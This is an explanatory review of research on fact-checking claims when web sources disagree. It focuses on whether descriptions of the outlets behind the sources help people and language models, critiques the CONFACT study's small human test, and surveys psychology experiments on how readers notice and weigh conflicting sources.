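# How well people fact-check claims when sources disagree, and whether information about the sources helps

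## The task, and what a source background is supposed to do

Fact-checking means deciding whether a public statement is true by comparing it with evidence. Journalists do it for a living, and many other people do it occasionally, usually by searching the web. The search often turns up one page that supports the statement and another that denies it. Researchers have recently begun to study how accurately people judge statements when sources disagree, and whether a short description of the outlet behind each page helps them.

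In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) divide automated fact-checking into three stages: detecting claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, and verifying the claim against that evidence. Disagreement between sources causes trouble at the verification stage. Nichols and colleagues cite an estimate that checking a single claim by hand can take a journalist a full day.

In October 2020, several outlets reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Emmanuel Macron's remarks about Islamist terrorism. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) opens with this claim to introduce CONFACT, a collection of claims on which web pages disagree. A Google search returned conflicting articles from Mehr News Agency, a semi-official Iranian agency, and the BBC. Fijivillage, a Fijian news site that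 relayed the BBC's coverage, reported that Pogba was planning legal action over "total fake" reports. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News rated the claim false and reproduced the Instagram post in which Pogba denied it.

A *claim* is a statement that someone can judge true or false, in this example that Pogba quit the team because of what Macron had said. A document's *stance* is its position on the claim. Mehr's article supports it and the BBC's refutes it. *Conflicting evidence* means at least one document that supports the claim and at least one that refutes it. The *verdict* is the checker's decision, which can be true, false or, if the test allows it, unsure.

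A single percentage describes performance badly because a checker may decline to decide. *Coverage* is the share of claims on which the checker gives a true or false verdict. *Accuracy when answering* is the share of those verdicts that are correct. Someone who judges ten claims, answers "unsure" on four and gets five of the other six right has a coverage of 60% and an accuracy when answering of 83%. If every "unsure" counted as a mistake, the same ten answers would score 50%.

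### What goes into a source background

When two documents contradict each other, the checker can ask who published them and why. Historians and journalists call this source criticism. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) proposed putting the relevant facts into a short text about each outlet, called a "media background check" or *source background*. A fact belongs in it if it can change how much some reader trusts that outlet relative to others. These facts usually include ownership, funding, intended audience, political leaning and record of failed fact-checks. Some facts matter only for one subject, such as evidence that an outlet is unreliable on health care.

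A *curated background* is a source background written by people. Researchers mostly take theirs from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a US-based website whose volunteers rate and describe news outlets. MBFC lists the Islamic Ideology Dissemination Organization as the owner of Mehr News Agency, and rates the agency's factual reporting "Mixed" and its credibility "Low", citing poor sourcing, state propaganda and conspiracy theories. It describes the BBC as funded mainly by a compulsory television licence fee, and rates its reporting "Mostly Factual" and its credibility "High". A reader given both entries with the two Pogba articles would probably side, correctly, with the BBC.

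Neither entry mentions football or gives an error rate, so the reader has to guess how much weight to give a "Mixed" rating. The Mehr entry is also partly out of date. MBFC updated it in December 2025, but it still describes Hassan Rouhani as Iran's president, an office he left in 2021. MBFC also revises its ratings over time, and the BBC entry, updated in April 2026, cites the broadcaster's editing of a Donald Trump speech as one reason for lowering its factual rating.

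MBFC has rated more than 11,000 outlets, but a web search can easily lead to one it hasn't rated. A language model can then write a *generated background*, usually from web search results. Some researchers use a *hybrid condition*, in which participants see curated backgrounds where these exist and generated ones for the rest.

In either form, the background should raise *discernment*, which is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. A background that made readers doubt every article equally would make them more suspicious but no better at the task. Schlichtkrull also concedes that a background is itself a document from a source, and a careful reader might want that source checked too. The method can only extend trust from sources the reader already accepts.

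### Disagreements with other causes

A source background addresses only one reason why documents disagree, which is that one of the publishers is unreliable. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements among Google results by cause, and several of its examples have nothing to do with reliability.

For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles showed that these years belonged to different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a car, so every date could be correct. Cattan and colleagues' annotators asked whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers at once, and if so, they did not treat the sources as contradicting each other. In such cases a source background can do harm, because it gives the checker a reason to reject a true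 answer from a poorly rated outlet.

Sources can also disagree because they were written at different times. A search for how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage returned pages with totals of 35, 37 and 38, because the number changed over the period in which the pages were written. The checker needs the publication dates, and knowing who owns each outlet is of little use. Other sources disagree because they use different data. Ge and colleagues found one source that said climate change has made hurricanes more frequent and another that used a different dataset and said it has not. A background might show that one publisher has an interest in the answer, which is a good reason to read its figures closely, but somebody still has to compare the datasets.

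Even a plain factual error may not be the kind that an outlet's reputation would predict. For example, one page gave 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*, but the season began on 4 April and ended on 30 May. This looks more like a mix-up than deceit, and a reader would be unlikely to catch it from a description of the publisher's politics.

*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) matches each cause of disagreement to a response. The checker should combine compatible answers, present the sides neutrally where the question is contested, prefer the newest figure where the facts have changed, and ignore a source that is wrong. Only the last response depends mainly on judging the source. Telling the cases apart is still hard for language models.

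It is hard to say how often sources disagree because one of them is unreliable. Of the 458 queries in Cattan and colleagues' collection, 297 involve some kind of disagreement, and the annotators attributed only 5 of those to misinformation. But the researchers picked the queries from existing collections, so these proportions do not describe web searches in general. They describe fact-checking even less well, because fact-checkers tend to choose claims that somebody already suspects are false.

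### How far a source background should move a verdict

Suppose two outlets contradict each other on a true-or-false claim. Outlet A is right about 90% of such claims and outlet B about 60% (both numbers are invented). On any such claim, the chance that only A is right is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance that only B is right is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Exactly one of them is right this time, so the odds in favour of A are 0.36 to 0.06, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 86%. A checker who knew nothing about either outlet would have to stay at 50%.

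This is the simplest case of a formula for combining any number of sources, given by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) in *Data Fusion*. A source with accuracy *p* gets the weight *np*/(1 − *p*), where *n* is the number of possible false answers. The checker multiplies the weights of the sources that support each answer and compares the products. A true-or-false claim has only one false answer, so *n* is 1. A's weight is therefore 9 and B's is 1.5, and the ratio is again 6.

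Now suppose that the background for B is wrong and makes it look better than it is. The checker does the same sum with the wrong number:

| B's accuracy according to the background | A right, B wrong | A wrong, B right | Checker's probability that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 86% |
| 85% | 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 | 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 | 61% |
| 95% | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 32% |

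An error in the background that leaves the two outlets in the right order makes the checker less confident, and perhaps changes a verdict to "unsure", but an error that reverses the order also reverses the verdict. In the last row, A is still the right choice in 86% of such disputes, so a checker who sides with B because of the background will be correct only about 14% of the time. A bad background can therefore be worse than none, since a coin toss would be right half the time.

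The calculation assumes an even prior, meaning that the checker thought the claim as likely to be true as false before seeing either outlet. If A's side had initially seemed to have only a one-in-five chance of being right, the odds would go from 1 to 4 to 6 to 4, a probability of only 60%. The calculation also assumes that the accuracy figures hold for this particular claim, and that each outlet is as reliable on true claims as on false ones. Ge and colleagues list as a limitation that they treat an outlet's credibility as fixed across topics and periods. Mehr's record on Iranian politics, for example, may not show how accurate its football coverage is.

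Extreme ratings need special care because Dong and colleagues' formula gives infinite weight to a source with an accuracy of exactly 100%, so no number of ordinary sources can outvote it. The formula also assumes that outlets make their mistakes independently, which is the assumption most likely to fail on the web.

### When outlets copy each other

The Pogba story is itself a case of copying, and Pogba called the result a "gossip chain". Alt News traced it to 195Sports and other Middle Eastern outlets. It became popular after the British tabloid The Sun picked it up, and the Indian broadcasters Republic and WION then ran it too. In a statement quoted in Al Arabiya's *Pogba denies UK tabloid report about quitting France team over Macron comments* (2020), The Sun said it reported the story after a sports website published it, and that The Mirror and Mail Online had done the same. When the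 reports spread, neither Pogba nor the French football association had made a statement.

A reader who searched that day could have found six outlets in agreement. Suppose each of them is right 60% of the time, and a single outlet with 90% accuracy contradicts them. If the six investigated separately, each contributes odds of 60:40, or 1.5, and together they contribute 1.5⁶, or about 11.4. The better outlet contributes 90:10, or 9, so the checker should lean slightly towards the six and give the dissenting outlet a 44% chance of being right. If all six repeated one report, they count as one source and that chance rises to 86%, though the checker may see the same seven pages in both cases.

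Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), worked out how to detect copying between sources in large databases. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only the first source is right about all five, and the fourth and fifth copy from the third. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the researchers. Independent sources often agree on the truth, because there is only one, but they seldom make the same error, so shared errors suggest copying. *Data Fusion* adds that a copier may verify or contribute some items itself, so discarding everything it provides would be a mistake.

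This method is much less useful to a person checking one claim than to someone managing a database, because it needs many items from each source. A true-or-false claim also has only one wrong answer, so any two outlets that get it wrong give the same wrong answer. By Dong and colleagues' formula, two independent sources with 60% accuracy will share a false answer 16% of the time if there is one possible false answer, but only about 3% if there are five. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) also points out that the test fails when the copied source is good, because there are then few mistakes to share.

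The practical remedy is to follow credits and links back to whoever first reported the story. A source background gives limited help with this, because it describes an outlet in general and not the origin of one article. A well-rated newspaper can reprint a rumour from a badly rated website, and the newspaper's rating then makes the rumour look more reliable than it is.

### Why automated tools have the same problem

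Many people now ask chatbots such questions. A language model on its own answers from patterns it learned in training. A *retrieval-augmented* language model searches for documents, ranks passages from them by relevance, and writes an answer based on the top passages. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes that work roughly this way.

The system's search can return the BBC and Mehr together, just as a person's can, and none of the three steps requires the system to check who published what. Nichols and colleagues observe that such systems often take retrieved text at face value or treat a high search ranking as a sign of credibility. Schlichtkrull describes one popular chatbot that denied war crimes after drawing on Syrian state news. Models can also favor the answer that more sources support. Ge and colleagues describe cases in which a model followed three low-credibility sources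 over a single authoritative one. With the invented accuracies used above, this is a mistake even if the three sources are independent, because their combined weight is about 3.4 against 9 for the authoritative source, which gives the latter a 73% chance of being right.

A developer can give source backgrounds to the model along with the passages, or show them to the person who makes the final decision. That person risks *overreliance*, which means accepting an automated tool's advice when it is wrong. If they see only the tool's answer, they may never learn that the sources disagreed.

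## The CONFACT test of people with and without source backgrounds

Ge and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether source backgrounds help people. Four people judged claims from CONFACT with and without backgrounds and scored about 50% in every condition. The experiment was too small to support the team's conclusions that curated backgrounds improve accuracy and that generated ones mislead.

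### Building the collection

Ge and colleagues took their claims from two existing datasets. AVeriTeC contains 4,568 real claims that 50 organisations had fact-checked, and FactCheckQA contains 20,871. They kept only claims with a clear verdict of true or false, and left out those from social media because search engines often fail to find them. This left 3,180 claims, 2,614 of them from FactCheckQA. Because they dropped the claims that AVeriTeC labels "Conflicting Evidence" or "Not Enough Evidence", "unsure" is never the correct answer in CONFACT, even if the pages a reader sees don't show whether the claim is true.

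GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as whether Nigeria had a population of 45 million at independence. The team entered these questions into Google between 12 and 19 September 2024 and saved the first ten pages for each. Some claims were several years old by then, such as one from October 2019 about the number of doctors in Nigeria, so the searches could return pages published long after the claim, including corrections.

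GPT-4 then judged the stance of every page three times. It saw only the web address the first time and the page's text the second time, and the third time it also had to write out its reasoning. The majority of the three answers became the page's stance, and by these labels 611 claims had conflicting evidence. (The paper gives this as 17.8% of the total, but 611 out of 3,180 is 19.2%.)

Human annotators then checked GPT-4's labels by reading pairs of pages, one labelled as supporting the claim and one labelled as refuting it. They also rated the outlets' credibility. Two annotators worked independently on each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. They confirmed the conflict for 287 claims, which is 47% of the 611 that GPT-4 had flagged and 9% of all the claims searched.

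CONFACT comes in two versions, ModC (for "model conflicts") and HumC ("human conflicts"). Both contain far more false claims than true ones:

| Version | Claims | True | False | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModC (GPT-4 saw a conflict) | 611 | 125 | 486 | 79.5% |
| HumC (people confirmed it) | 287 | 51 | 236 | 82.2% |

The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.586 on Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and, as *K-Alpha Calculator* explains, can account for how far apart two ratings are. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With two equally common labels, raters who guess would disagree half the time, so an alpha of 0.586 would mean disagreement on about 21% of items.

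Ge and colleagues call this "strong agreement", but such values are usually rated much lower. *Inter-rater reliability assessment for the new-born screening quality assurance* follows Krippendorff's own suggestions and treats values above 0.80 as good, values from 0.67 to 0.80 as low, and values below 0.67 as "really low". The raters in that study reached 0.59 when they classified the quality of dried blood spots, almost the same figure as for CONFACT, and the researchers judged it inadequate.

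CONFACT's true and false labels come from the original fact-checks, not from these annotators, so low agreement doesn't make the labels wrong. But low agreement does make it less certain that every HumC claim has one page that plainly supports it and another that plainly refutes it, because some of the pages may be ambiguous.

### The test of people

For the human test, Ge and colleagues selected 20 claims and recruited four researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Each participant judged ten claims across three settings: one without source backgrounds, one with curated backgrounds from MBFC, and a hybrid condition. Participants could answer "unsure".

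| | No background | Curated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.45% | 50.34% | 48.47% |
| Difference from no background | | +0.89 points | −0.98 points |

The team concluded that people often answer "unsure" when the evidence conflicts, that curated backgrounds "boost accuracy", and that the generated backgrounds in the hybrid condition tend to add noise and mislead. They advised developers of fact-checking tools to put accurate data about sources ahead of broad retrieval, and fact-checkers to treat AI-generated evidence as an aid and not an authority. This may be good advice, but it needs better support than these three scores.

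### Differences smaller than one answer

If four participants judged ten claims each in every condition, there were 40 judgements per condition, and changing one would move the score by 2.5 percentage points. The curated score is 0.89 points above the score with no background, and the hybrid score is 0.98 points below it. Both differences are less than half the effect of changing one judgement.

A score near 50% from 40 independent judgements has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 7.9 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, about 15 points either way, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 65%. For a difference between two such scores, the margin is about 22 points. The best estimate for curated backgrounds is a gain of 0.9 points, with a range from a loss of about 21 to a gain of about 23. This experiment could easily have missed a real ten-point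 improvement, which would matter a great deal to a fact-checking organisation, or a ten-point harm.

These margins assume that the judgements were independent, which they probably weren't. The 40 judgements covered 20 claims, so each claim had two readers on average. Two people who read the same misleading page are likely to make the same mistake, which makes the true margins wider. However, if the same participants judged the same claims in all three conditions, comparing their answers directly would be more precise, because a hard claim would lower all three scores together. That comparison requires the number of verdicts that changed in each direction, which the paper doesn't report.

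Even the figure of 40 is a guess, because "10 claims across three settings" could mean ten in each condition or ten in all. If it means ten in all, each condition had about 13 judgements, one answer counted for 7.5 points, and the margin of error on each score was about 27 points. If it means ten in each, every participant made 30 judgements on 20 claims, so they must have judged some claims more than once. They may have remembered the pages or wanted to stick to their earlier verdict. The order of the conditions would then matter, but the paper doesn't report it.

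### Scores that do not fit 40 judgements

The three scores can't be simple percentages of 40 judgements, because those would all be multiples of 2.5%. Giving half a point for "unsure" would allow multiples of 1.25%, which don't match the scores either. A score of 49.45% needs at least 91 right-or-wrong judgements, with 45 correct. A score of 50.34% needs at least 145, and 48.47% needs at least 163. Four people judging ten claims could have made that many only if they gave several judgements per claim.

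The team may have got these decimals by calculating each participant's accuracy without the "unsure" answers and then averaging the four results. Suppose the participants gave 7, 8, 9 and 9 definite verdicts and got 5, 3, 4 and 4 of them right. Their average accuracy would be 49.45%, the published figure for the condition without backgrounds. Other combinations and scoring rules could produce the same number, so this example shows only that the decimals aren't necessarily an error.

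The paper does not report how many judgements each score is based on, how often participants answered "unsure", or how those answers counted. The version that Ge and colleagues published in the proceedings of IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference, gives the same description and scores without these details.

Without this information, it is hard to say whether the participants did badly. If "unsure" counted as a mistake, careful participants could have scored 50% even if they were usually right when they gave a verdict. If the team left out "unsure" answers, a score of 50% means that the participants' verdicts were no better than chance.

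### The mix of true and false claims

The team doesn't say how many of the 20 claims were true or how it chose them, so a score near 50% also means little. If the selection had the same mix as all of CONFACT, about 16 of the claims were false, and a participant who always answered "no" would have scored about 80%. A random selection would usually contain between 13 and 19 false claims. But the team may have deliberately picked ten true and ten false claims, in which case always answering "no" would score 50%.

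The participants presumably didn't know how many of the claims were false, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not answering "no" every time. The bigger problem is that when most claims are false, a source background that only made people more suspicious would raise their accuracy without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. Separate scores for true and false claims would have shown whether this happened.

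It is also unclear whether participants saw two pages per claim or all ten, and whether they could search the web. In Schlichtkrull's earlier experiment, some participants who received no source backgrounds looked for similar information online. If Ge and colleagues' participants did the same, any benefit from providing backgrounds would look smaller than it is.

### What the hybrid condition can show

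The curated and hybrid conditions use the same MBFC texts wherever these exist, so they differ only for outlets that MBFC hasn't covered. Schlichtkrull found MBFC entries for 29 of the 40 sources in a similar set of disagreements. If coverage was the same in this test, only about a quarter of the sources had a generated background in the hybrid condition, but the paper doesn't give the actual number.

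This limits what even a much larger version of the experiment could show, because its hybrid condition compares generated backgrounds with blank spaces, not with curated backgrounds of the same outlets. To find out whether language models write worse backgrounds than people do, researchers would have to give some participants the curated text and others the generated text for the same outlets. To blame generated backgrounds for mistakes in the existing test, they would at least have to show that the mistakes occurred on claims where those backgrounds appeared.

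### What the same backgrounds did for language models

Ge and colleagues also ran a much larger test on Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Mistral 7B, three small language models from 2024. They split the saved web pages into passages of at most 256 words, chose the five that best matched each question's keywords, and gave them to the model. In some conditions they added a source background after each passage. The model either answered the question directly or first wrote out its reasoning about any contradictions.

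The team reported accuracy and *macro-F1*. An F1 score combines two things, the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right and the share of the true claims that it finds. Macro-F1 averages this score with the corresponding one for "no" answers, so the rare true claims count as much as the common false ones. Always answering "no" on HumC gives an accuracy of 82.2% but a macro-F1 of only about 45. The results on HumC's 287 claims were as follows, with accuracy first and macro-F1 second:

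| Model and method | No background | Curated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct answer | 70.0 / 63.8 | 72.8 / 66.5 | 74.9 / 68.1 |
| Llama, reasoning first | 76.0 / 65.5 | 78.4 / 66.1 | 73.9 / 61.2 |
| Qwen, direct answer | 77.7 / 67.8 | 78.4 / 68.1 | 78.8 / 68.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning first | 72.5 / 64.3 | 72.5 / 67.8 | 74.2 / 68.3 |
| Mistral, direct answer | 76.0 / 67.9 | 78.4 / 69.8 | 78.8 / 70.8 |
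| Mistral, reasoning first | 73.9 / 68.0 | 77.0 / 72.4 | 76.0 / 71.1 |

Curated backgrounds raised macro-F1 in all six rows and never lowered accuracy. The hybrid backgrounds did about as well and gave higher accuracy than the curated ones in four rows, although they made Llama clearly worse when it reasoned first. So the models' results do not match the team's description of people, whom curated backgrounds help and generated ones harm.

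The gains from curated backgrounds are small, at most nine more correct answers out of 287 in these six rows. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), an evaluation across several fact-checking datasets including AVeriTeC, warns that differences of less than 5 accuracy points may reflect errors in the labels rather than real differences in ability. Every accuracy gain in the table is below that threshold. Still, curated backgrounds never lowered a score here, which is some evidence that they help, because all three conditions used the same claims and labels.

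Results were less consistent with another method, in which the team told the models to find and ignore misleading passages. Curated backgrounds raised Llama's accuracy from 69.7% to 71.4% but lowered Mistral's from 77.4% to 75.3%. According to the paper's text, backgrounds also raised Llama's macro-F1 by 10 points on the larger ModC version. The results table doesn't support this, since the largest gain from adding a background is 3.2 points for these three ways of answering.

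The backgrounds helped less when the system used them before the model wrote its answer. Removing pages from low-rated outlets made almost no difference with curated ratings, and with hybrid ratings it cut Llama's accuracy on direct answers from 70.0% to 64.5%. Adding a credibility score to each passage's relevance score when ranking passages lowered the accuracy of all three models with curated ratings. Ge and colleagues suggest that a reliable outlet may not have the most relevant passage, and that removing an unreliable page can also remove the misleading claim that the model needs to see. Putting a short source background beside each passage keeps all the evidence, so the model can still use a well-supported statement from an unreliable outlet.

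A stronger model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, gained little from curated backgrounds. When it reasoned first, its accuracy rose from 78.2% to 79.1%, according to the paper's last appendix. These percentages fit 478 and 483 correct answers out of 611, a gain of five claims.

### Why the models' scores cannot be compared with people's

The models scored roughly 70% to 80% and the people about 50%, but this doesn't show that the models are better at the task. The participants could answer "unsure", and may have lost a point for it, while the prompts that asked the models to reason told them to finish with "yes" or "no". A model could therefore gain points by guessing correctly where a person might answer "unsure". This difference also makes it unclear what Ge and colleagues mean when they write that people's "unsure" answers mirror the models' performance.

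The claims were different too. The models answered all 287 or 611 questions, most of which have the answer "no", while the participants judged 20 claims whose mix of answers is unknown. A system can get high accuracy on CONFACT by answering "no" often. When the team had each model answer separately from each of the five passages and took the majority answer, all three models scored 82.9% on HumC. That is only two more correct answers than a system would get by always answering "no", and their macro-F1 was only 49. No other method had a higher accuracy on HumC, with or without source backgrounds.

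A fair comparison would give people and models the same claims and passages, let both answer "unsure", and report how often each gave a definite answer and how often those answers were correct.

### Later work with CONFACT

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the human test. Researchers have since used CONFACT to test software. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge each document's stance and score its quality, based partly on the source's reliability. The system adds up the scores on each side, then rechecks the supporting evidence before accepting a claim as true.

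The system was 88.4% accurate on HumC and 89.4% accurate on ModC, clearly above the roughly 80% from always answering "no". Zhang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on true and false claims. Always answering "no" would score 50% on this measure, while the system scored 74.3% on HumC and 81.6% on ModC. Given the number of true and false claims, these figures imply that the system got about 96% of the false claims right on HumC but only about 52% of the true ones. On ModC, it got about 95% of the false claims and 68% of the true ones right. This may be partly because the system rejects a claim when the two sides tie or the evidence is insufficient. That rule suits a collection in which four out of five claims are false, but would do worse on a more even one.

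Zhang and colleagues also ran their own version of Ge and colleagues' method with GPT-4o and short source backgrounds. It scored 75.9% on HumC and 80.8% on ModC. They did not run it without backgrounds, so these scores don't show how much the backgrounds contributed. When they removed the structured details that accompany the documents, such as pointers to the source, their own system's scores on CONFACT did not change. Its advantage on these claims therefore probably comes from how it processes and weighs the text, not from information about who published it.

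Studies with human readers have mostly asked for opinions about the backgrounds. Participants in Schlichtkrull's experiment found it easier to decide which source to trust when they had a generated background, but the experiment did not measure whether their answers were correct. Nichols and colleagues describe Ge and colleagues' analysis of backgrounds as qualitative. In their own study, two team members rated 108 generated backgrounds for qualities such as clarity and relevance, but nobody used the backgrounds to judge a claim.

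## Weighing disagreeing sources without help

Most people who check a claim have only their search results, with no background information about the sources. They have to notice that two pages disagree, look at who published each one and decide whom to believe. If they still can't decide, they have to search further. Psychologists have most closely studied how people notice disagreements, usually with university students and short texts.

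### Contradiction draws attention to sources

When two sources agree, a reader can merge their statements into one account and forget who said what. If one source says a fire was an accident and the other says it was sabotage, the reader can't merge their statements but can still make sense of the text by linking each statement to its source. The *discrepancy-induced source comprehension* hypothesis therefore predicts that contradictions make readers pay more attention to sources.

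Braasch and Bråten (2017), in *The Discrepancy-Induced Source Comprehension (D-ISC) Model*, propose that when a reader meets two conflicting statements, the second automatically brings the first back to mind because they share words and ideas. In their model, the reader notices the conflict, then deliberately examines the sources for an explanation.

In 2012, Braasch and colleagues tested the hypothesis by tracking the eyes of French undergraduates as they read two-sentence news stories. In one story, an art critic reported that the audience had cheered a new show at the Paris opera, but a lighting technician said half of them left before the intermission. In the consistent version, the critic reported booing instead. After a contradiction, students looked back more often and for longer at the words that named the sources, and they later remembered the sources better.

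Rouet, Le Bigot and colleagues (2016), in *Whose story is this?*, measured the effect in written summaries. Twenty-six American students summarised eight such stories in one sentence each, with the text still in front of them. They mentioned a source in 49% of summaries of contradictory stories and 17% of summaries of consistent ones. After allowing for differences between students and between stories, the team estimated an odds ratio of 10.9 (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 31.5). The raw percentages give a ratio of about 4.6. In a second experiment, 24 French first-year students mentioned sources less often overall, in 36.5% of summaries of contradictory stories and 13% of summaries of consistent ones. The effect was similar for sources that were people and sources that were documents or organisations.

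The other half of the American students' summaries of contradictory stories left out the sources. In 25% of the summaries, students softened a statement so that it no longer contradicted another, for example by writing that many people liked the opera but others left early. In another 11%, they included only one side of the story. A fact-checker who did either could miss that one source was wrong. But the students had been asked to write something short, so those who left out a contradiction may still have noticed it.

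These stories also made the contradictions unusually easy to spot. The two statements were next to each other, and the contradictory versions joined them with a phrase such as "On the contrary" or "Nevertheless". Readers comparing web pages seldom get such a signal. The pages may not even use the same words, so a reader who doesn't know that carbon dioxide is a greenhouse gas could miss a contradiction between a page about carbon dioxide and one about greenhouse gases.

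Schoor, Rouet and Britt (2022) tested something closer to ordinary web reading in *Effects of context and discrepancy when reading multiple documents*. They gave 160 German university students pairs of separate texts, each 160 to 180 words long and attributed to a named expert, and asked them to write a short overview of each pair. When the texts contradicted each other, students switched between them more often but did not spend more time reading them. They also cited sources more often, with an odds ratio of 3.67. However, the raw share of overviews that cited sources rose only from about 69% to about 76%, far less than the increase in Rouet and colleagues' experiments.

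The students' purpose mattered more. Half of them imagined writing for a professor, and the other half imagined making notes for their own podcast. When two texts contradicted each other, the professor group mentioned the disagreement in 74% of their overviews, and the podcast group in 42%. Someone who looks up a claim out of curiosity is more like the podcast group. The experiment measured only what the students chose to write, so they may have noticed more contradictions than they mentioned.

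Readers may pay less attention to who said what when texts agree than when they contradict each other. In an experiment that Braasch and Bråten review, American students read several texts about social media. When texts made the same argument, the students remembered it better but were more likely to confuse who had made it. Such confusion makes it easier to mistake copied reports, like those about Pogba, for independent ones.

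### From noticing a source to believing it

Stadtler and Bromme, two psychologists who study how people read conflicting scientific claims, distinguish between regulating a conflict, which means recording who said what, and resolving it, which means deciding who is right. A reader who reports only that the critic and the technician disagree has regulated the conflict, but a fact-checker has to resolve it. To use the sources to do that, the fact-checker needs facts that bear on how reliable they are.

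Readers do seem to favour facts about what a source knows. In *Readers' Selective Recall of Source Features as a Function of Claim Discrepancy* (Saux, Ros and colleagues, 2018), 62 students read stories that described each speaker in two ways. One detail concerned the speaker's knowledge, such as a policeman having examined the electrical installation, and the other concerned appearance, such as a wool sweater. When speakers contradicted each other, students' memory improved more for what the speakers knew than for how they looked.

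Readers in earlier experiments remembered details about sources poorly. Saux and colleagues cite one experiment in which readers saw five facts about a text's source, including the author's credentials and the publication date, and recalled fewer than one on average. Forgetting matters less to someone who can reopen the page, but most people who check claims have several pages to compare and may not bother to reopen them.

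Readers also seem to use source information when it can help them decide between conflicting claims. In *Eyes on the Source!* (2020), an eye-tracking study, 144 people read two conflicting scientific claims. They looked more at the source information when one source was more trustworthy than the other than when both were highly trustworthy or neither was. In *Readers' Processing and Use of Source Information* (2019), readers agreed more with the more trustworthy source's claim than a control group did.

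An experiment by Kammerer and colleagues suggests the same for web pages. German students read two pages about a fictitious nutritional supplement, one from a trade association and the other from an independent society. Students whose pages disagreed spent longer on the "about us" information and trusted the trade association's page less than students whose pages supported each other. Schoor and colleagues point out that the trade association may have looked more trustworthy to the second group because another page had confirmed its claim, so the disagreement itself may not have lowered trust.

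People may ignore a source's credibility unless they are asked to make a judgement. In experiments by Sparks and Rapp, summarised in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, participants read about a character described by an honest or a dishonest source. The source's honesty made little difference to how they read the story unless they had to judge how likely the character was to behave in a certain way. Fact-checking is an explicit judgement, so it should encourage people to use what they know about a source. But Braasch and Bråten suggest that readers who know nothing about either author may find it pointless to think about them, and may instead ignore one side or soften the contradiction.

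None of these experiments tested whether attention to sources leads to correct verdicts. Many of the stories had no correct answer, and Schoor and colleagues made their experts equally trustworthy.

### How CONFACT's annotators rated the sources

CONFACT's annotators rated each source's credibility from 1 to 5 and chose its type, after they had opened the page and decided whether it supported the claim. Their ratings therefore probably reflect both the article they had just read and what they already thought of the outlet. Ge and colleagues describe them as non-experts. The counts in the paper's appendix give these percentages:

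| Type of source | Ratings | Unreliable or very unreliable | Neutral | Reliable or very reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream news | 619 | 4% | 37% | 58% |
| Government | 147 | 1% | 5% | 95% |
| Academic | 115 | 10% | 16% | 74% |
| Non-profit | 207 | 2% | 29% | 69% |
| Social media | 90 | 31% | 52% | 17% |
| Other | 248 | 15% | 38% | 47% |

Ge and colleagues report that annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral (the counts give 95.6%), and conclude that the annotators often overestimated these sources. But more than a third of those ratings were neutral, which is little evidence of trust. The annotators seldom called a news source unreliable, but they also called news sources reliable less often than academic, government or non-profit ones.

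It is unclear whether the annotators were too generous, because the paper describes their comparison with MBFC in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, MBFC flagged 30% of "misleading sources" as unreliable, and the annotators classified 69.8% of "these" as trustworthy. The appendix says that journalistic experts found 30% of the mainstream news sources not credible.

If the main text is right, MBFC flagged 30% of the sources already known to be misleading and missed the other 70%, though the paper doesn't explain how the team identified the misleading sources. The word "these" could refer to all the misleading sources, in which case the annotators did not trust 30.2% of them and did about as well as MBFC. It could also refer only to the sources that MBFC flagged, in which case the annotators trusted about 70% of those.

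If the appendix is right, the 30% is a share of all mainstream news sources. That would be about 186 of the 619 ratings, but the annotators rated only 27 as unreliable. At least 159 sources that MBFC considers unreliable would then have received a neutral or better rating. The true number could differ, because MBFC hasn't rated every outlet.

The appendix's version fits the team's conclusion better, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which version is correct. Either way, the comparison measures agreement with MBFC, not whether the annotators could pick the right side. Researchers could use CONFACT's labels to count how often the higher-rated page was also the correct one, but Ge and colleagues don't report this.

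### Leaving the page to check who runs it

Readers who don't recognise an outlet can use *lateral reading*, which means leaving the page soon after opening it and searching other sites for information about its publisher. They thereby put together a rough source background themselves.

The term comes from *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, in which Wineburg and McGrew (2019) watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. In one task, participants compared an article from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US paediatricians, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers considered the Academy more reliable. Most students preferred the College, and several historians thought both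 were reliable.

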